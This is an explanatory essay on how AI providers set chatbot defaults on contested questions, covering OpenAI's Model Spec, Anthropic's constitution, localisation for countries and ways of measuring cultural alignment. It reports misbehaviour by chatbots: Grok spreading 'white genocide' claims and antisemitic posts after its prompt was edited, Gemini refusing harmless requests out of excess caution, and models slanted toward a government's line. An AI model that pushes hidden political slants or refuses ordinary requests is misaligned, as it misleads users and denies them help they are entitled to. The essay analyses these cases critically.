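A chatbot's provider sets its default behaviour, which is how it answers before any customer or government gives it instructions. OpenAI publishes the rules behind its defaults in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in its constitution. Both companies fix some behaviour for everybody and let deployers and users change the rest, so the documents show which kinds of bias each company considers negotiable.

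### From a written rule to an answer

OpenAI published the newest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compares it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers the two similar in philosophy and practice. He adds that the five values frequently conflict, and that much therefore depends on which instruction takes priority.

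Providers have to train a language model to follow their written rules. Typically, people or other models judge which of several replies fits a rule best, and training makes replies of that kind more likely. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. OpenAI teaches some models the text of its safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before replying, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Once a model is in use, the provider can change its behaviour within minutes by editing the system prompt.

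Training only approximates the behaviour a provider specifies. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, and no training can cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then go wrong when the situation changes.

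*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against rules of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Language models did the grading, and newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Still, the scores are too low to treat a published rule as proof of how a model behaves.

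### Who outranks whom

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, deployers (which OpenAI calls "developers") direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI gives every rule and instruction one of five levels of authority. Mowshowitz found this order fundamentally unchanged in the newest version of the Model Spec. The examples below come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

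| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec | Nobody | Do not discriminate by protected traits when helping with decisions |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | OpenAI | Comply with applicable law |
| Developer | Deployer, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the deployer can change the defaults | A shop's chatbot does not bring up rival shops |
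| User | User, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Deployer or user, by explicit instruction | Take an objective point of view |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Deployer or user, even by implication | Do not avoid a topic because it is controversial |

Root and system rules are fixed as far as deployers and users are concerned. The Spec's remaining rules are defaults.

OpenAI makes equal treatment of people a root rule, which deployers cannot override, but political balance is only a user-level default, which a deployer can switch off with one sentence. In OpenAI's example of equal treatment, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem for marking twice, first as the work of a student called Mike and then as Maria's, and the model must give both the same mark.

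The fixed rule is less demanding than it looks, because identical proofs are the easy case. If a college used the model to rank applicants and one group ranked lower, the rule would not specify which error rates to equalise or how large a gap to accept. It also allows exceptions where the law or context requires them.

OpenAI's rule against avoiding controversial topics is even easier to override than its rule on balance. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising event is itself a kind of agenda, since it favours the established account. But the rule is a guideline, the weakest level, so a deployer can keep its chatbot off politics without mentioning politics in its instructions. An instruction to help people with recipes is enough. That is sensible for a recipe app, but a government department could use the same freedom to keep its chatbot from discussing the department's failures.

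OpenAI's "red-line principles" rank above the levels and are promises about what the company will allow. Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged in the newest version. They rule out using the models for severe harms such as weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance, and for excluding or manipulating people on a large scale. They also commit OpenAI to protecting privacy and keeping humans in control of AI.

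OpenAI makes further promises for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It says people should have access to safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It also says customisation, including for particular countries, should not override anything above the guideline level except to comply with the law, and promises never to use system messages in these products to compromise objectivity on purpose. OpenAI encourages but does not require deployers to follow the same principles, so the same model can be even-handed in ChatGPT and openly partisan in another deployer's app.

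### What Anthropic lets others change

Anthropic introduced its current approach in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes the constitution as an 84-page document meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" in place of a list of rules. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the difference widened with the October update.

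The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Outside these, Anthropic wants Claude to treat a deployer, which it calls an "operator", much as a new employee treats a reasonable manager. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should require a stronger reason the more harm the instruction could do. Deployers can give Claude a persona, confine it to certain tasks, or widen or narrow what users may change. Users can then adjust its behaviour themselves, for instance by asking for blunt criticism. Claude should scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests to be careful.

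Some protections for users apply whatever the deployer wants. Claude should tell people what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services if a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or deceive users in ways that harm their interests.

Anthropic's default for contested political and moral questions resembles OpenAI's. Claude should give balanced information in neutral terms and generally not share its own opinions, unless a deployer has changed this default. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

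The two companies differ more over unusual instructions. A deployer who knows OpenAI's levels of authority can usually predict which instruction will win, whereas Claude has to judge whether the deployer's purpose is plausible. That judgement could protect a user from instructions that OpenAI's rules would allow. But Claude learned it from Anthropic, so the provider keeps more control over the decision. *Claude's Constitution* applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

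### One question at every level

Under OpenAI's objective point-of-view rule, the model should follow the best evidence on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

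OpenAI gives "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example of an open moral question. The table shows how the October 2025 rules apply to that question and to related requests.

| Situation | What the model should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has given instructions | Describe the main positions without choosing one | The objective point of view is the default |
| A deployer's system prompt tells it to answer as an opponent of euthanasia | Argue against legalisation | A deployer can explicitly override the default |
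| The same app, but the user asks for a neutral answer | Keep to the deployer's position | Deployers outrank users |
| A ChatGPT user asks for the best case for legalisation | Make that case | A user can explicitly override the default |
| ChatGPT has a stored memory that the user is Catholic | Still describe the main positions | Background information is not an explicit instruction |
| A deployer wants a message that plays on elderly voters' fears before a referendum | Refuse | A root rule bans targeted political manipulation |

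The second row follows an example in the Spec in which a deployer tells the model to oppose affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the correct reply begins with a plain "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know a deployer has changed the default. It adds that some forms of deliberate deception break its usage policies, but those rules govern customers, and enforcing them is separate from training the model.

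In the third row, the model should preferably mention that it cannot answer the way the user wants. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that a deployer has restricted to metric units. If a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the chatbot should explain that it can't use miles and give the figure in kilometres. A user who gets such an explanation at least learns that a restriction exists.

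The fifth row could become harder to apply. The newest Spec has a subsection on how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. OpenAI said in March 2026 that truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks, so that users can see the shift. A model that remembers a user's religion might therefore use it to choose relevant examples, but must not let it decide which side gets the better argument.

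Even the first row leaves much to judgement. The model should give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, but OpenAI does not specify which population's acceptance counts, and euthanasia is much more widely accepted in the Netherlands than in many other countries. The exception for human rights is also less clear than the slavery example suggests. Some opponents of euthanasia believe it violates the right to life, and some supporters believe banning it violates a right to die with dignity. By listing euthanasia as an open question, OpenAI has rejected both groups' view that human rights already settle it.

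### Can a provider avoid judging morality?

OpenAI accepts that its models will sometimes follow instructions that many people think are wrong. It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and it does not want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

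A company with hundreds of millions of users would have extraordinary influence if its models refused every instruction its staff considered morally mistaken. This is a good reason for providers to limit such refusals. A hospice that opposes euthanasia and a campaign to legalise it can both build on the same OpenAI model without first persuading the company that they are right.

OpenAI makes moral judgements throughout its Model Spec. When a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the model should warmly say yes, and dwelling on the country's unfinished work for marginalised people would violate the Spec. When a user asks about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the model may report human rights criticisms but should not recommend replacing it with modern courts. These choices are defensible, but other companies could reasonably make different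 ones.

In the same article, OpenAI describes deciding what "helpful and safe" means as inherently value-laden, and says that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs a model should make. Its argument supports a provider that makes few moral rulings, publishes them and lets other people override its other defaults.

Letting deployers overrule users is another value choice. OpenAI expects competition to restrain deployers, since users will leave those who impose too many restrictions. This may work for an irritating shopping assistant, but it works badly when people cannot leave, as with a benefits office's chatbot, and cannot work at all when they don't notice the slant. Someone whose app gives them a confident case against affirmative action has no neutral answer to compare it with.

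Most people also keep the settings they are given. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that before the release of GPT-5, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used ChatGPT's slower "reasoning" models each day. GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it, and the shares soon rose to 24% of Plus subscribers and 7% of free users. This was a choice about quality, and people may care more about moral viewpoints than about which model they get. But they have to notice that an answer has a viewpoint before they can ask for a different one.

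Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about euthanasia and 5% of them request a particular perspective. The provider's default then shapes the other 9.5 million answers. If 1% of those readers changed their minds as a result, that would be 95,000 people influenced by a decision they had no part in. Users can override the default, but this does little to reduce the provider's influence over those who don't.

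A provider cannot avoid setting a default, because the model has to do something when a contested question arrives, and refusing is also a default. The best defence of OpenAI's choice of a balanced default is that people on both sides can accept it. Stray and colleagues' American survey supports this, since readers approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that took their own side. This is a reason to prefer balance for people who will never change the setting, at least in the United States and on the issues the survey covered.

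### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, a default in Google's Gemini overrode users' requests. Users who asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained the failure the next day. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan still defended the original aim, saying that people who ask for a picture of football players may want to see a variety of people, but that a request for a white veterinarian with a dog should produce exactly that.

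Gemini's historical images were errors, even by Google's own standards. In OpenAI's terms, Gemini applied a guideline about variety as a root rule. A request that mentioned a time and place should have overridden that default.

Even with that error fixed, Google would still have to decide what to show when a user asks for football players and gives no other detail. The players could reflect the world's population, the user's country or the people who play professionally. Once somebody has picked one of these, an engineer can train a model to match it and measure how closely it does.

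### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI's trouble with Grok in 2025 came from changes to the instructions given to the model. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

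On 14 May, Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

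On 8 July, after xAI itself updated the code that fed instructions to Grok, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X. The company apologised four days later and blamed the update, which had been active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist posts, and the underlying language model was not at fault.

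If xAI's accounts are right, a few sentences in the prompt were enough to make the same model produce propaganda, without any retraining. A bias test run the week before would have missed the change. Such changes are also easy to hide. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to undermine objectivity in ChatGPT, which covers this kind of interference, but outsiders cannot check that it is keeping the promise unless they can see the messages. OpenAI notes that even deployers may not know that a system message exists. Publishing prompts, as xAI now does, helps, but it reveals nothing about post-training.

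### Asking the public

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. Since 2025 the company has also tried to find out whether the public agrees with the spec.

In August 2025 OpenAI published findings from an exercise in what it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by how well they followed its Model Spec, and looked for disagreements between the two rankings.

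OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the Spec. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the adopted changes among the September 2025 edits, which clarified the sections on restricted content and truth-seeking. Some participants favoured letting models write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its ban.

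A thousand people is enough to estimate an overall majority, with a margin of error of about three percentage points if the sample were random. For a country with 50 participants, the margin would be about 14 points, too wide to show whether that country wanted a different default. Averages can also hide the disagreement that the exercise is meant to address. If 60% of participants prefer one answer about euthanasia, the ranking identifies the more popular answer, but the other 40% may have good reason to object to living with it. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which suggestions to accept, so participants could advise the company but not bind it.

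In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. An experimental model trained on the public constitution did about as well on tests of ability as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on the Bias Benchmark for QA. This was promising, although both the participants and the benchmark were American.

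Unlike these surveys, a deliberative poll is designed to measure what people would think after hearing more from the other side. The organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In one poll, held in Texas in 2019 with just over 500 American voters, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%.

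*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses these changes of opinion as a benchmark for chatbots. The researchers took results from four earlier polls by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, then had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models. The conversations changed people's opinions substantially, and tended to move them in the same direction as deliberation had. A provider could use such a test to set a default for how a model discusses contested proposals. The model would try to influence people only as a fair discussion would, rather than try to have no influence at all.

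That is an attractive idea, but a positive correlation doesn't rule out a chatbot that pushes opinion towards one side. Suppose deliberation changed support for four left-wing proposals by +10, +5, −5 and −10 percentage points, and a chatbot changed it by +12, +8, +2 and −4. The correlation would be 0.99, but deliberation would leave average support unchanged while the chatbot would raise it by 4.5 points. A tester would therefore need to check the average shift as well.

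The benchmark also depends on the people who organised the polls. They chose the proposals, the briefing materials and the experts, and a different panel might have led participants to different views. The participants were all American, and they talked with one another, which may change minds in ways that a model should not imitate in a private conversation. A provider that adopted the benchmark would leave part of its choice to a few thousand citizens who had taken time to think about the issues. Someone who believes that euthanasia is always wrong could accept the procedure as fair and still reject its result.

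## Country-specific versions of chatbots

Because no default suits everyone, a provider might give each country its own version of a chatbot. Localisation means changing a model's language, content or behaviour for one country or market. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as adding the local public holidays. People disagree about versions that change which opinions a chatbot treats as reasonable or which subjects it will discuss.

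### What localisation changes

Four kinds of change often go under the same name.

| Kind of change | Example | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Answering in Emirati Arabic instead of formal Arabic | Whether native speakers find the answer correct and natural |
| Local facts and law | Telling a tenant in Estonia how much notice the landlord must give | Whether the answer matches the statute |
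| Moral and political outlook | Assuming that adult children should take in an ageing parent | Whether the answer matches what people there say in surveys |
| Forbidden content | Refusing to write an insult to the Thai king, which is a crime in Thailand | Whether the chatbot blocks what the law forbids and nothing else |

Questions about a country's language and local facts mostly have right answers. A survey can show what people there think about ageing parents, but it can't determine whether a chatbot should agree with them. A lawyer can explain what a law forbids, but the provider still has to decide whether to obey it or leave the market.

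Adapting a single chatbot answer to a country can involve several kinds of change. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russian officials say Estonia joined by consent. A chatbot history tutor that follows the Estonian curriculum supplies local content and also takes a side in a political dispute. The evidence supports the Estonian account, so the tutor should give the same answer to students in any country.

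### How providers and governments make the changes

The quickest way to adapt a chatbot to a country is through the system prompt, where a sentence such as "the user lives in Estonia" can change which law the model describes. Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's request, suits laws and curricula because staff can update the documents without changing the model. Post-training changes the model itself, so it can affect answers on subjects that no instruction mentions. A filter only blocks particular requests or answers.

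Users saw the difference between a filter and post-training in early 2025, when they tried R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On DeepSeek's website, the chatbot sometimes began answering a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre before a filter replaced the text with an apology. People who downloaded R1 and ran it themselves avoided the filter, but the model still often refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position. The American company Perplexity then post-trained R1 again, on about 40,000 prompts, to remove this behaviour. Anyone with the necessary skill can do the same to a model whose weights are public.

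*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government's choice of supplier determines which methods it can use. If the government pays for online access to a foreign company's model, it can write prompts and add documents, but the company controls the underlying model. If it licenses a base model or downloads an open one, it can do the post-training itself. Building a model from scratch also gives it control over the training data, but few countries can afford it.

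### Guessing the user's country from the language

A chatbot's answer can be correct for one country and useless to someone who lives in another. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether models infer a user's country from the language of the question. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance and protection from discrimination. They put each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Mandarin Chinese, under three system-prompt conditions. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's institutions each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

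When the researchers gave no system prompt, the American models assumed Chinese institutions in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 0.4% of their answers to English ones. For the Chinese models, the figures were 62% and 8%. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of all answers to English prompts assumed American institutions, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese ones. All seven models showed the same tendency, so a model's country of origin did not explain the pattern.

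A Mandarin speaker in Singapore or California could therefore get confident advice about the wrong country's pensions. The prompts were only a few words long, and real users often give more clues, so the percentages probably overstate how often this happens in conversation. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user lives or state which country its answer covers. People with very different values could accept this technical fix.

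### What OpenAI allows to vary

OpenAI set out its localisation policy on 6 February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, which argues that most countries cannot build a leading model and need to adapt an existing one. The policy covers OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI planned to start with ten national or regional projects.

According to the policy, AI should use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". Some of the limits apply to every deployment, and others apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers.

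| Commitment | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The red-line principles, including the bans on persecution, large-scale manipulation and eroding participation in civic life | Every deployment, including those for governments |
| Localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented" | OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT |
| Each response must disclose what type of information the law has forced OpenAI to remove, and why | OpenAI's own consumer products |

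The rule on facts is clear enough for a question about the shape of the Earth, but on moral questions it is hard to separate tone from balance. An answer about euthanasia could open with the law on assisted dying for a Dutch user and with religious objections for a Polish user. Both answers might contain the same facts and still leave readers with different impressions.

OpenAI promises that its notices will not reveal the removed content, and that ChatGPT will also mark any information it has added. A user would learn that something was missing, but not how much it mattered. Removals are easiest to report when a filter blocks a particular passage. A model post-trained to favour one account of an event may never write the other, so there would be no deleted passage to report. OpenAI would have to train the model to mention the omission.

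The only pilot the policy names is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. It adds local curricula and teaching methods to ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for education. The pilot grew out of the national AI Leap programme, which planned to start with 20,000 students in the 10th and 11th grades in September 2025. Most of the localisation concerns language and facts. A teacher can compare the chatbot's answers with the curriculum, and parents can read the curriculum and object to it.

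### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported on a more contentious project in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, an article for the news site Semafor. OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the United Arab Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government.

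One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This claim rests on a single source and does not show that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI planned to use post-training because retraining a whole model would cost too much.

OpenAI would continue to offer ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE, with a notice wherever Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti imagines a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request breaks the law. The notice would honestly disclose the restriction, but the user would still have no answer.

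The UAE is also a source of money for OpenAI. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI was seeking more money from Middle Eastern investors when it signed new deals in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to accommodate the government, whether or not it does so.

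Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* carries the state news agency's account of the four deals, signed on 2 November. Three of them bring OpenAI's models to the state oil company, the sovereign investor Mubadala and government departments. The fourth is a five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to spread the models through government, business and education. The announcement does not mention a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's political outlook. The five-year agreement might include one, or the two sides might have dropped the idea. Essaid's (2026) *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* cites a senior official who said the government's partnership with OpenAI began early in the year, around the time of Semafor's report.

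The government project that did appear applies local rules. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system that helps officials check permit and certificate applications against policies and regulations, and is already in use for food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, which they could not do with a political line built in through post-training.

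### Does the ban on changing facts cover a government version?

OpenAI promises not to change the balance of facts and to disclose removed content, but it lists both promises among its commitments for products that it provides directly to consumers. Read literally, they do not cover a version made for the Emirati government.

The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec apply wherever its models run, according to the company's localisation policy, but they make an objective point of view only a default, which a deployer can override. If a company may build a chatbot that opposes affirmative action, then under the same rules a ministry could build one that defends the monarchy. The ministry could not override OpenAI's ban on discrimination or its red lines on persecution and manipulation.

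How much this matters depends on who uses the chatbot. A press officer whose job is to defend the government already knows its position when drafting speeches with the chatbot, but a student who uses it for homework may take its account of the government as fact. The five-year agreement covers education. OpenAI could decide that a one-sided chatbot for a whole school system amounts to large-scale manipulation, which its red lines forbid everywhere. However, OpenAI does not explain in its policy when one-sidedness becomes manipulation, so it would be making that judgement about its own customer.

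The name could also mislead people. If the government version were called ChatGPT, its users could reasonably expect the protections that OpenAI advertises for ChatGPT. OpenAI could prevent this confusion by extending its promises on facts and notices to every version that a government offers to the public.

### China's content rules

In mainland China, the state sets the standard for all chatbots offered to the public. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required them to uphold "core socialist values". The measures prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages national unity, and require providers to take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation, health and other characteristics. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment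 and register its algorithm.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document published in 2024, set tests with pass marks for these duties. It lists 31 risks, including eight about core socialist values and nine about discrimination. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The table gives the figures from the 2024 document.

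| Test | Questions used | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The questions a model should not refuse include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider cannot comply by filtering out everything political. It has to make the model answer these questions acceptably, which in practice means changing the outlook its answers express through post-training or instructions.

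Two testers with the same questions and marking guide could agree on whether a model meets these rules, which makes the rules look like the technical standard for bias that many people want. But somebody had to choose the questions and decide which answers are acceptable, so an answer about Taiwan's status that passes in Beijing might well fail a test written in Taipei.

The pass mark is also a weak guarantee against discrimination. The main bank of 2,000 questions has to include only 50, or 2.5%, on each kind of discrimination. A model could give unacceptable answers to every question about discrimination based on health and still score above 90% overall.

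The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that both China and the United States are trying to control what their models say, at home and abroad. But the American order on "woke AI" covers models that federal agencies buy, while China's rules cover any chatbot a company offers to the Chinese public.

### Jais, a model built for Arabic speakers

Other governments have sponsored their own models. Lu and colleagues mention SEA-LION in Singapore, ILMU in Malaysia, and Falcon and Jais in the UAE. The developers of Jais aimed to fit Arabic dialects and culture better than global models did.

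The developers trained the first version, released in 2023, on about 395 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only 116 billion were Arabic, even after the developers repeated some of the Arabic text. The rest were English and computer code. Because so much more English text was available, a model built for Arabic speakers still learned mostly from other people's writing.

In October, *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported on Jais 3, the newest version, which Abu Dhabi's AI university and Inception42 developed. The Jais platform can transcribe formal Arabic and the dialects of 19 Arab countries. This helps people whom other chatbots misunderstand, and native speakers can verify it. But a model can handle a dialect well without reflecting its speakers' views. Similarly, ILMU's lead over global models is on tests of skill in Malay.

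### Asking a model to answer as another country

The easiest way to change the values a model expresses is to tell it which country to represent. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tried this with eight models and six countries. They used a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores a population on six dimensions, including individualism and respect for authority. For each country, they added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's.

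Without instructions, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. When the system prompt named a country, seven models moved closer to their targets overall. Among the models that had started near any country, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most. Its total distance from the six countries fell by 24%, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1 moved further away, and its total distance rose by 27%.

The strangest result was for France, where naming the country in the prompt increased the models' combined distance from it by 14%. All eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, finished 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. A government that bought a "French" chatbot made this way might therefore get one that is closer to the United States. No model came close to China either, including the two from DeepSeek.

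Scores like these can also make a model look aligned by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of almost every scale. Suppose a model scores 50 out of 100 whichever country it represents. It will be 2 points from a country that scores 52 and 30 points from one that scores 80. The model will seem to represent the first country well only because that country's score happens to be near 50.

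### DISCA: a panel of imagined residents

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate method, DISCA, which changes a model's decisions without retraining it. The researchers tested it mainly on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Millions of people had already answered such dilemmas in an online experiment called the Moral Machine, so the researchers knew how often people in each country spared, for example, the young or the larger group.

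For each dilemma, DISCA works roughly as follows:

1. It asks the model to choose as a young, a middle-aged and an older resident of the country, and as a resident with the country's overall profile. The descriptions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.
2. It averages how strongly the model favours each option in the four roles.
3. It makes a small adjustment to the average if two separate calculations agree on it.
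4. After the first 50 dilemmas, it blends the result with a running average of its earlier decisions for that country.

The researchers measured misalignment as the distance between the model's choices and people's choices on six attributes, such as age, sex and the number of lives:

misalignment = √Σ(m − h)²

Here m is the share of dilemmas in which the model spares one side, h is the corresponding share for people in the country, and the sum runs over the six attributes. Across 20 countries, DISCA reduced average misalignment in all seven models tested, by between 10% and 24% in six of them and by 3% in the smallest. In the model used for the comparison, a plain prompt describing the country's values had almost no effect, lowering the score from 0.454 to 0.452, while DISCA lowered it to 0.346.

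A lower misalignment score does not always mean that a model has learned a country's priorities. Suppose people in a country spare the larger group 70% of the time and the younger group 60% of the time, while a model spares them 10% and 100% of the time. The misalignment on these two attributes is 0.72. Moving both of the model's figures halfway towards 50%, which requires no information about the country, gives 30% and 75% and lowers the misalignment to 0.43. The model still gives more weight to youth than to group size, while people do the opposite.

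Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives better scores to less extreme decisions. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, improved by 21%, but its pattern across the six attributes still had no correlation with people's. The researchers also gave two models profiles of the wrong country. This worsened the smaller model's score by at most 0.003, whereas DISCA had improved it by about 0.09 in the main test, so most of that improvement did not depend on using the right country's profile. The wrong profile worsened the larger model's score by about 0.02.

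DISCA did improve results on some other tasks, such as judging whether behaviour fits local social norms. But when the prompt already stated the relevant norm, the unmodified model did better. A deployer who knows the local rule should probably state it in the prompt, and use DISCA's imagined residents only for questions where nobody has written down a rule.

### Unstable measurements

These results all assume that a model has cultural values that a survey can measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three parts of that assumption: whether a model's apparent values stay stable when the test changes, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model adopt a culture's perspective.

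None of the three held up well. Changing the question format changed the results, agreement on one set of issues poorly predicted agreement on the rest, and prompts had inconsistent effects. A provider could therefore choose a format that makes its model seem to represent a country well, and a critic could choose another that makes the same model seem foreign.

In Luther and Brown's study, two American models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, scored closer to Iran than to the United States by default. It is more likely that a few survey answers about work and leisure happened to produce similar totals than that either model reflects typical Iranian views on religion or the family.

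Measurement is still useful despite these findings. If a model gives the same answer across many wordings, languages and orders of the options, a tester can be more confident that the answer reflects a lasting tendency. Dao-Sy and colleagues presented each dilemma in both orders as one such precaution. A country that commissions a local version could ask for the average and range of results across many such variations.

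### What a national average hides

Even a perfectly measured national average may describe hardly anyone in the country. Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 1 to 9 how acceptable divorce is. In one country everyone answers 5, and in another, half the people answer 1 and half answer 9. Both averages are 5, but a chatbot that treated divorce as moderately acceptable would suit everybody in the first country and nobody in the second.

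Using the majority view instead of the average helps less than one might expect. If 60% of people support a policy in one country and 40% support it in another of equal size, a single worldwide default in favour of the policy would match the views of half of all users. Separate defaults that followed each country's majority would match 60%, an improvement of ten percentage points, but four in ten people in each country would still get a chatbot that disagreed with them.

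The result also depends on whom the survey includes. Foreign nationals make up nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE, so the average view among residents could differ greatly from the average among citizens, and neither necessarily matches the political line that Semafor's source described. The World Values Survey covers only about 66 countries and territories. In countries where criticising the government is dangerous, people may also give interviewers safe answers instead of their real opinions.

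DISCA's panel has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its imagined residents differ by age, but the panel has no separate members for religious minorities, migrants or regions. Dao-Sy and colleagues say their measure shows how well a model reports what a population said, not whether a majority's preference should govern a decision. They also warn against inferring anyone's values from nationality, and would have the system follow a user's stated preference instead of the national estimate.

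## Limits on local choice, and who answers for it

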